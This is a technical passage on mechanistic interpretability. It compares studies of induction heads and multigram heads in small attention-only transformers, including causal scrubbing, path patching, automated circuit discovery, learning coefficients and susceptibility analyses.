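The three-token window in the scrubbing study could not separate the effect of longer matches from that of a preference for copying some tokens over others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the two in sequence. The longer window added 6.6 percentage points, and letting head 1.5's keys depend on the attended token added another 18.3. The opposite order might divide the gain differently, but longer matches seem to account for less of what the minimal circuit misses than examples like "Dursley" and "bursar" suggest.

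### Parroting

The researchers got the idea for the last step by looking at individual passages. They fixed one text, drew many replacement texts, and coloured each token by its average change in loss, this time keeping the sign. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model tended to do worse on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had already appeared.

They proposed that head 1.5 follows a second rule besides induction, which they call parroting. Under this rule, a token that has appeared once is likely to appear again, whatever comes before it. This is much like the crude copying in one-layer models. It doesn't need a previous-token head, only keys that carry the identity of the attended token and a QK circuit that favours tokens that tend to recur. In another passage, head 1.5 repeatedly attends to proper nouns such as "Brazil" and "UFC", largely regardless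 of context.

One can write the head's attention score as a sum of two terms,

$$s_{ij} = m(t_i,\, t_{j-1}) + r(t_j),$$

where $m$ rewards a match between the current token and the one before the candidate, and $r$ rewards candidates that often recur. Suppose there are ten positions, a match scores 5, a name elsewhere in the text scores 3 for recurring, and everything else scores 0. The match then gets 0.84 of the attention and the name 0.11. Without a match, the name gets 0.69. On these made-up numbers, the head behaves like an induction head when it can and like a crude copying head when it can't.

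This also means that not all of the 18.3 points come from parroting. The $r$ term can also help induction by favouring some candidates over others when several follow a match. The added paths let the keys use the attended token for either parroting or induction.

To get more direct evidence, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored the three-token version on two subsets of tokens. The first uses the scrubbing study's list, which selects positions by the current token, where induction tends to help. The second contains repeats, which are tokens that had already appeared in the passage and are not among the 200 most common. The unexplained error was 0.219 out of 0.907 nats on the first subset and 0.777 out of 1.444 on the second, so the induction paths explained 76% and 46% of the heads' effect, respectively.

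That difference fits parroting well but doesn't prove it. Many repeats are also cases of induction, so the second subset mixes the two. A sharper test would add the paths for parroting and check whether the error decreases mainly on repeats that follow no match, but the researchers give only the overall score for their final version.

Head 1.5 does both induction and crude copying, so ablating it measures more than the effect of the two-head circuit. If copying suffers, some of the damage may come from losing the crude copying, which matters for the claim that induction heads are responsible for the model's copying. One head doing both is not especially surprising, since an induction head needs an OV circuit that copies whatever it attends to.

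### Two baselines that disagree

The absolute figures in the path-patching paper need some caution. Its text gives the average change from scrambling both induction heads as 0.702 nats over the full data set, but a later table gives 0.432. The same table puts the unexplained error of the three-token version at 0.244, so the proportion explained would be 65.2% with the first baseline and 43.5% with the second. The paper reports 55.2%, which would need a baseline of about 0.545.

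The percentages may come from a different run than the table, or the table may describe a slightly different experiment. Either way, neither baseline is safe to use, and the 76% and 46% for the subsets are approximate because they come from the same table.

The scrubbing study's three-token version also scored 76% on tokens from the same list. The windows and measures differ, so the exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from which tokens they count.

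The subset figures also suggest why scrambling the heads in the scrubbing study raised the average loss by only 0.053 nats, which is oddly small. If the average absolute change on the same kind of tokens is really 0.907, cancellation alone could explain the gap only if scrambling lowered the loss on some tokens almost as much as it raised it on others. That is hard to believe for tokens chosen because induction is useful, so the scrubbing study more likely counted the unselected tokens as zero.

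### What each percentage measures

The four figures cited for the basic circuit each come from a different calculation. Two of them, 99% and 65%, come from Adam Scherlis's idealised attention patterns, while causal scrubbing gives 35% and path patching gives 28%.

| Score | What the researchers replaced | Tokens | What counts as 0% | Do opposite errors cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (Scherlis) | The previous-token head's attention pattern | Not stated | That head ablated | Yes |
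| 65% (Scherlis) | The induction head's attention pattern | Not stated | That head ablated | Yes |
| 35% (*causal scrubbing results on induction heads*) | Unlisted inputs to two induction heads | Those after a listed token | Both heads run on another text | Yes |
| 28.2% (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | Unlisted inputs to two induction heads | All | Both heads run on another text | No |

The most important difference between the studies is what they leave intact. Scherlis gave the induction head a ready-made attention pattern and left its value inputs alone, so his experiment shows how well a head would do if it attended by the simple rule. The other two studies computed the head's attention from restricted inputs, so they show whether the trained weights can implement the rule using only the wiring in the minimal circuit.

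A head can do well on the first test and badly on the second if its queries rely partly on the copies of the current token that layer 0 writes. The ideal pattern bypasses the queries, so the source of their information doesn't matter. Patching those copies disrupts the queries, even if the head follows exactly the simple rule in the intact model. The 65% is therefore closer to a measure of how well the rule describes the head, while the 35% and 28% are closer to measures of how well the assumed paths account for the information it uses.

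The percentage also depends on the denominator, which is how much the ablation raises the loss. Suppose an explanation leaves 0.02 nats of loss unexplained. If disabling the head raises the loss by 0.05 nats, the explanation recovers 60%. If a harsher ablation raises it by 0.10 nats, because it also disturbs layer normalisation, the same explanation recovers 80%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, where the intact model is usually right and very confident, running it on the wrong text raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%.

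Their experiments on GPT-2 Small show that the choice of replacement can change a result. The unmodified model completes prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, while replacing that input with its value on a prompt containing another number lowered it only to 88.0%. The noise removes the information that the last token was a number at all, whereas the replacement removes only the information about which number it was.

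The same problem affects recent work on larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps a set of named heads and replaces the output of every other head at the final position. Changing the replacement value moved the results by up to a nat in either direction. In the intact models, the margin to be explained was only 0.55 on one kind of label and 1.14 on another.

None of the four percentages is a share of the model's copying, and averaging them would be meaningless. Comparing versions within one study is more reliable.

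### Sufficient and complete

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their measure tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Their example is a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. If there are five components, a hypothesis that lists any three of them scores 100%, because those three always determine the outcome, even though it omits two that do the same thing.

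Attention can produce a similar effect without a literal vote. In the toy example with ten positions, a match that scores 5 gets 0.94 of the attention. A second route that adds 2 to the score raises this to 0.99. Removing the second route changes little, so it looks unimportant. But it carries the same information and could matter a lot when two earlier passages compete.

Different sets of paths can therefore pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two distinct circuits each preserve the model's performance on a task. It measures their similarity by dividing the number of connections they share by the total number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 5 in common, have an overlap of 5/35, or about 0.14.

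The warning applies mainly to high scores. The final version's 73.5% doesn't show that only its paths produce the heads' effect, or that the unlisted paths produce the other 26.5%. The minimal circuit's low score is less ambiguous, since paths that fail to reproduce the effect are not sufficient for it. That score can still be too low, because the patched paths feed in misleading information.

### Letting an algorithm find the circuit

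All these hypotheses came from researchers who already knew what an induction head should look like. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit without such a hypothesis. It starts with the whole model and works backward from the output. At each connection, it replaces the value with one from another text, or with zero, and measures how much the predictions change. If the change is below a set threshold, it permanently removes the connection.

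They tried it on induction in Redwood's two-layer model, which has 305 connections, counting each head's queries, keys and values separately. By the same count, a minimal circuit with two induction heads needs roughly 20. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens and scored only the second B in each A B … A B. They measured the KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities over the whole vocabulary and is zero only if they are identical.

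Of the six tasks used to test ACDC, induction was the only one with no complete circuit from earlier research to check against. The evaluation could therefore measure only how closely a circuit of a given size matched the model, not whether ACDC had found the right one. For circuits with more than 20 connections, ACDC did slightly better than two rival algorithms.

As a control, Conmy and colleagues also shuffled the weights inside the heads, which destroys the model's ability to do induction, and had the algorithms search the shuffled model for a circuit that imitates the original. All the algorithms got much closer to the original with the trained weights, so they were detecting real structure. But the two rival algorithms also had some success with the shuffled model, which suggests that they can find circuits that don't exist.

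When either of two connections can perform the same function alone, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because removing it does no harm, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny artificial network. The routes that bring the current token to an induction head's queries overlap in much the same way, so ACDC could delete several that the model normally uses. Its result on induction also depended on the order in which it tested the heads.

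### Statistical tests of the circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took an induction circuit that ACDC had found by setting connections to zero, and put it through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each beat the other about half the time. The tolerance allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
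- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance on an input should be unrelated to the intact model's performance on it.
- **Minimality:** deleting any connection in the circuit should do more damage than deleting one from a random path added to it.

The circuit passed the second and third tests but failed the first. On only 3% of inputs, it gave the correct token a higher probability than the full model did. None of the four circuits from trained models passed this test, and the induction circuit did best overall. It also matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections.

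The failure is less serious than the 3% score suggests, because the equivalence test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that did worse by a thousandth of a nat on every input would score 0%. Passing the independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the researchers found no significant relationship (p = 0.669), and they did not study how often their test misses a real one. Setting many connections to zero can also disrupt the rest of the model enough to make its performance erratic, which would make a pass more likely.

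Passing the minimality test also doesn't favour the two-head explanation over the longer lists of paths. Shi and colleagues tested the circuit that ACDC returned and found that none of its connections was superfluous. If that circuit contains same-position paths, the result is evidence that those paths matter.

More recent methods analyze the weights within individual heads. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) splits the weights of a two-layer, attention-only model into smaller components. That model has one head per layer and was trained on an artificial induction task, so the study does not retest the circuit in a language model. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes an automated search in deeper attention-only models, also with one head per layer, whose task required applying induction twice in a row. The search found the weights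 that the task strictly requires and a few "aiding" weights, which raise accuracy slightly by drawing attention away from irrelevant tokens. A search that treats each head as a unit, as ACDC does, could not have detected the aiding weights.

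## What the other heads in the same models do

The Timaeus model is the easiest place to test the claim of a "near-complete account" of a whole model, because its researchers have assigned a role to all 16 heads. Heads 0.1 and 0.4 are previous-token heads, 1.6 and 1.7 are induction heads, and 0.5 attends to the current token. The other eleven store common sequences of tokens, and Wang and colleagues call them multigram heads.

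### A census of sixteen heads

In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its average and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program sorted these into four kinds, checking first whether a prediction continued a repeated sequence, then whether it completed a pair, such as brackets or "neither … nor". It then checked for listed phrases with a gap, such as "prevent … from", and finally for runs of adjacent tokens that appeared at least twice. The researchers also read through examples themselves.

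| Head | Type | What it mainly helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Multigram | Phrases with prepositions |
| 0.1 | Previous-token | Repeated sequences, especially proper nouns |
| 0.2 | Multigram | Common phrases, text after a closing parenthesis |
| 0.3 | Multigram | Common phrases |
| 0.4 | Previous-token | Repeated sequences, especially dates and runs of spaces |
| 0.5 | Current-token | Not fully understood |
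| 0.6 | Multigram | Common phrases, text after a quotation |
| 0.7 | Multigram | Brackets, including nested ones |
| 1.0 | Multigram | Numbers, prices, "years ago" |
| 1.1 | Multigram | Proper nouns, "more … than" |
| 1.2 | Multigram | Dates, starts of sentences |
| 1.3 | Multigram | "Neither … nor", "most … ever", abbreviations |
| 1.4 | Multigram | News phrases, "prevent … from" |
| 1.5 | Multigram | Closing brackets and quotation marks |
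| 1.6 | Induction | Repeated sequences, especially in code |
| 1.7 | Induction | Repeated sequences |

Some heads are much more specialised than others. Of the predictions that worsened most without head 1.5, 98% closed a bracket or a similar pair. The figure was 43% for head 1.3 and 23% for head 0.7, although the program missed some of the brackets that head 0.7 helps with.

Wang and colleagues used "multigram head" for every head that did not fit one of the other types. The label is still informative, because the four kinds of pattern account for almost all of the affected predictions, though in some cases only after inspection by hand. But the census covers only each head's largest effects, which may be a small part of what it does. It also has no category for crude copying, where a head promotes an earlier token regardless of what came before that token. A multigram head that slightly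 raised the probability of every name already in the text could easily go unnoticed.

The proportions vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the same model three more times with different random seeds, and every run produced one current-token head. Two of the four runs have two previous-token heads and two induction heads. The other two runs have only one of each, so 14 of their 16 heads are outside the minimal circuit. These counts don't measure how much each head lowers the loss.

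### How precisely a head's weights must be set

To compare heads without deciding in advance what they do, Wang and colleagues measured how precisely each head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. They hold the rest of the model fixed and consider all the nearby settings of one head's weights that change the loss by less than some tolerance $t$. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of those settings. The refined local learning coefficient is

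$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} .$$

The coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved. If only one weight matters and the loss rises with the square of its error, $V(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ and the coefficient is 1/2. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient, and a weight adds 1/4 if the loss rises with the fourth power of its error. Two weights that matter only through their sum add 1/2 between them, because an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Many changes to an attention head's weights cancel in this way. For example, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every attention score unchanged.

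Nobody can compute this volume for a head with thousands of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average loss at the sampled weights} - \text{loss at the trained weights}\bigr).$$

The samples come from a noisy form of gradient descent. Random noise pushes the head's weights around, while the gradient and a penalty on distance pull them back. The factor $n\beta$, set to 30, controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. If the sampled weights raise the loss by 0.5 nats on average, the estimate is 15.

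Like the coefficient for the whole model, this one is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss. The true coefficients of a transformer are also unknown, so there is nothing to check the estimates against. Wang and colleagues are more confident in the order of the heads than in the values.

The sampler may also move too far from the trained weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the method on Pythia-1B, a much larger model with MLP layers. With the usual settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When a penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the penalty. If the same happens in the Timaeus model, the estimates describe a much wider region than the definition is meant to cover.

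### Simple rules and stored phrases

Wang and colleagues tracked each head's coefficient through training and used a standard clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape. The groups matched the types in the census. In layer 1, four different algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Allowing more groups also split off heads 1.3 and 1.5, the two that specialise in paired constructions.

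The grouping was less tidy in layer 0, where the first split put head 0.0 with the previous-token and current-token heads, perhaps because it attended to spaces at first and only later became an ordinary multigram head. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and with eight curves per layer the usual measures of clustering quality were not much help. Still, the groups fitted to the first run also fit the other three runs, with a few exceptions.

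The final coefficients fit an intuitive idea of complexity. The layer-1 heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, and those with lower ones did induction or bracket matching. An induction head can apply one rule to every repeated pair of tokens, whereas a head that memorises multigrams has to store something about each one.

However, a head can also have a low coefficient because the model barely uses it, so changing its weights does little harm. Wang and colleagues report that the final coefficients rank the heads in nearly the same order as an ablation that replaces each head's output with its output on another text. The coefficient may therefore partly measure how much the loss depends on a head, so the low values for induction heads are only moderate evidence that their rule is simple.

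The coefficient is more informative when researchers change the text on which they measure the loss. Heads 1.6 and 1.7 finish with almost identical values on the ordinary training data, but the value for 1.6 is clearly higher on computer code. This led Wang and colleagues to predict that 1.6 specialises in repetitions common in code. Ablation supported this, since the predictions that suffered most without 1.6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that suffered without 1.7. The two induction heads are therefore not interchangeable, and an experiment on only one would give an incomplete picture of how the model copies.

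### How multigram heads work together

A single head can predict token C from an earlier token A and the current token B, but longer patterns may need more than one head. In "(see the table [on page 4] below", the next closing bracket should be round because the square pair is already complete. A head that attends to opening brackets using only token embeddings will attend to both, without information about which is still open. An earlier layer could supply that information.

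Wang and colleagues found the first sign of such cooperation by using a one-layer transformer as a reference. They measured how precisely each head's weights must be set to reproduce the one-layer model's predictions, which include simple multigrams but nothing that needs two layers. Early in training, this measure closely followed the ordinary coefficient. It began to fall relative to the coefficient in stage LM3, when previous-token heads form, with an especially large relative decline in the layer-0 multigram heads. This was surprising because ablations showed that these heads helped with multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads were shifting away from simple sequences to support the layer above.

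Some sequences moved from one head to another during training. At step 8,500, head 0.0 helped to predict "years ago". By the end of training, head 1.0 had taken over that phrase, and head 0.0 helped to predict "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago". Head 0.7 initially completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", as well as "more … than". It later stopped doing this and came to affect many of the same bracket predictions as head 1.5.

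The most direct evidence is an experiment on artificial sentences with parentheses:

1. Wang and colleagues replaced head 1.5's output with its average. The loss rose sharply, so the model needs this head to close brackets.
2. They restored head 1.5 and averaged the outputs of the layer-0 multigram heads instead, saving what 1.5 computed under those conditions.
3. They ran the intact model again and inserted only the saved output of 1.5. Any damage in this run must come from what the layer-0 heads contribute through head 1.5, since everything else they do is back to normal.

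The third run raised the loss on nested brackets, and this effect appeared in training at about the time the researchers had predicted. On brackets that were not nested, the same procedure also raised the loss during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of training. Head 1.5 had apparently learned to close a simple pair without the layer below, but it still needed that layer for nested brackets.

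Composition scores suggest that the cooperation extends to other heads. During LM4, when the induction heads form, K-composition between the layer-0 and layer-1 multigram heads began to rise. The scores from a given layer-0 head to each of these layer-1 heads changed almost together. Wang and colleagues call the whole arrangement the multigram circuit.

The induction circuit also uses K-composition, but its rule applies to any pair of tokens, whereas the multigram heads handle particular sequences and paired symbols that the model learned in training. A two-layer model therefore combines its layers for other purposes as well as copying.

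The account of this second circuit is much less complete. Averaging the layer-0 heads changes the queries, keys and values of head 1.5 at once, so the experiment does not show that the information enters through the keys. The evidence for that claim is composition scores, which cannot distinguish useful connections from interference. It is also unclear what the layer-0 heads write about an open bracket, since head 0.7 spreads its attention widely instead of focusing on the opening bracket.

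### Grouping heads by their susceptibilities

A census depends on the patterns that researchers think to look for. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, tried to find groups of heads in the same model without specifying the groups in advance. They used susceptibilities, the measure that Wang and colleagues later used to follow the circuit through training. If $L$ is the overall loss, $\ell$ is the loss on one token, and $w$ stands for sampled weights near the trained weights $w^*$, a head's susceptibility is essentially

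$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\,L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell(w) - L(w)\,\bigr].$$

After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means the head probably helps predict this token, because changes that hurt the model overall also tend to hurt this prediction. A positive value means the trained head may be lowering the token's probability, because changes that hurt the model overall tend to raise it. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression.

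The analysis starts with a table of susceptibilities that has a row for each token and a column for each head. The tokens come from sources including code, patents, court opinions and emails, with 20,000 from each. Principal component analysis, applied separately to each layer, then finds the patterns that account for most of the variation.

| Component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Interpretation |
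|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike, mainly to the starts and ends of words |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

The second component has positive weights on heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in layer 0 and on 1.6 and 1.7 in layer 1, and negative weights on all the others. Tokens at one end are mostly continuations of repeated sequences, and those at the other end are mostly ends of words. The match with the known heads is unlikely to be due to chance, because there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups and the expected division appeared in both layers in all four training runs.

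Even so, the method did not recover the induction circuit entirely without help. It groups heads that respond alike, but the analysis treats each layer separately, so it does not show that head 0.1 supplies anything to head 1.6. Baker and colleagues recognised the component because they already knew the heads and had labelled repeated sequences in the data. The match in layer 0 also requires counting the current-token head as part of the circuit. When they repeated the analysis using whole-dataset averages over the course of training, it again separated the induction heads from the layer-1 multigram heads but no longer grouped the induction heads with the previous-token heads.

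The percentages measure variation in susceptibility. Something that affects all heads alike can dominate that variation without contributing much to any prediction, so induction could still be important to the model despite the small percentages.

The heads outside the circuit tend to suppress repeated sequences. In text that repeats the phrase "Prior Art", for example, the susceptibility of several heads rises on the repeated tokens. The susceptibility of the multigram heads in layer 1 also becomes more positive as the context grows, which would make sense if these heads suppress copying, since a longer text has more to copy. A head trained to complete common phrases would often favour a different token from the one that appeared last time.

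It is uncertain whether these heads reduce copying. For the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, susceptibilities barely correlated with the effect of ablating a head on the same token. They were also unrelated to a simple measure of which tokens a head's output weights promote. The division into heads that help copying and heads that oppose it is also relative, since repeated sequences in patent text shift the susceptibilities of head 1.6 in the same direction as those of the multigram heads, but by less. Measuring the model's copying before and after ablating the multigram heads would be a better test.

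### Counting spaces

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues mapped the same kind of data. Each of about 260,000 tokens has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and a method called UMAP places tokens with similar values close together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads form, repeated sequences separate from the rest of the map.

The maps also show spaces that follow other spaces forming a fin at the edge, roughly ordered by how many spaces come before them. The longest run in the sample is 665 spaces. This fin is the structure mentioned earlier for distinguishing spaces. The census did not include it, and it is easy to overlook with a method that examines one head at a time because it probably involves many heads.

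UMAP can create clusters that don't exist in the original data, so the researchers varied its main setting over a wide range and kept only the features that appeared every time. The fin was one of them. It also appeared in the three other training runs, though it did not always develop through the same steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be partly due to their tokeniser, which often makes a space a separate token. A model with a different vocabulary might benefit less from counting spaces.

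### Changing the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, went from observing these groups to changing them. They altered the training weight of the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit in the second component. More weight made the circuit form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented it. In the same way, they stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar structure for brackets and other delimiters.

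This shows that the component reflects something in the data that drives the circuit's formation, which a correlation in a finished model could not show. The result is not very surprising, though, because many of the selected tokens continue repeated sequences, and a model should learn to copy sooner if copying reduces its loss more. The experiment also does not show how much of the finished model the circuit explains.

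The list of patterns is much longer in a larger model. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M in *Towards Spectroscopy* and found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, including sentence openings, exponents in mathematics and brackets in function calls. About half matched features found in a related model using sparse autoencoders. Pythia-14M has MLP layers, so the count does not apply to the attention-only model.

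### What the original authors claimed

This is largely consistent with the account of Elhage and colleagues, who never said that induction was all their two-layer model did and proposed treating most of its heads as skip-trigrams. Similarly, the Timaeus census lists eleven heads that mostly complete familiar sequences, many of which are skip-trigrams in the original sense. For example, a head at "urs" that attends to "D" and promotes "ley" uses a skip-trigram with no tokens in the gap.

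Their description fits less well where the multigram heads depend on one another. Disrupting the layer-0 heads' influence on head 1.5 affects nested brackets, which would not happen if each head applied its own list of skip-trigrams. The spacing structure does not fit easily either. These findings are from the Timaeus model, but the corrected composition diagram for Anthropic's own model also suggests that heads depend on one another.

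A label such as "multigram head" also explains much less than the induction rule. With the rule, we can predict what an induction head will do with a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training. To predict what head 1.4 will do, we need the list of phrases it has stored, and the researchers compiled their list partly by reading examples. Elhage and colleagues compared one-layer models to a large database, and that comparison applies here too.

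The Timaeus model may have to do more of this memorising than other two-layer models. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so an ordinary word such as "wavelength" takes three tokens and has to be learned as a multigram. Anthropic's models have a vocabulary about ten times as large, with single tokens for many more words. They also have 24 heads instead of 16, so the share of heads that store sequences could be quite different.
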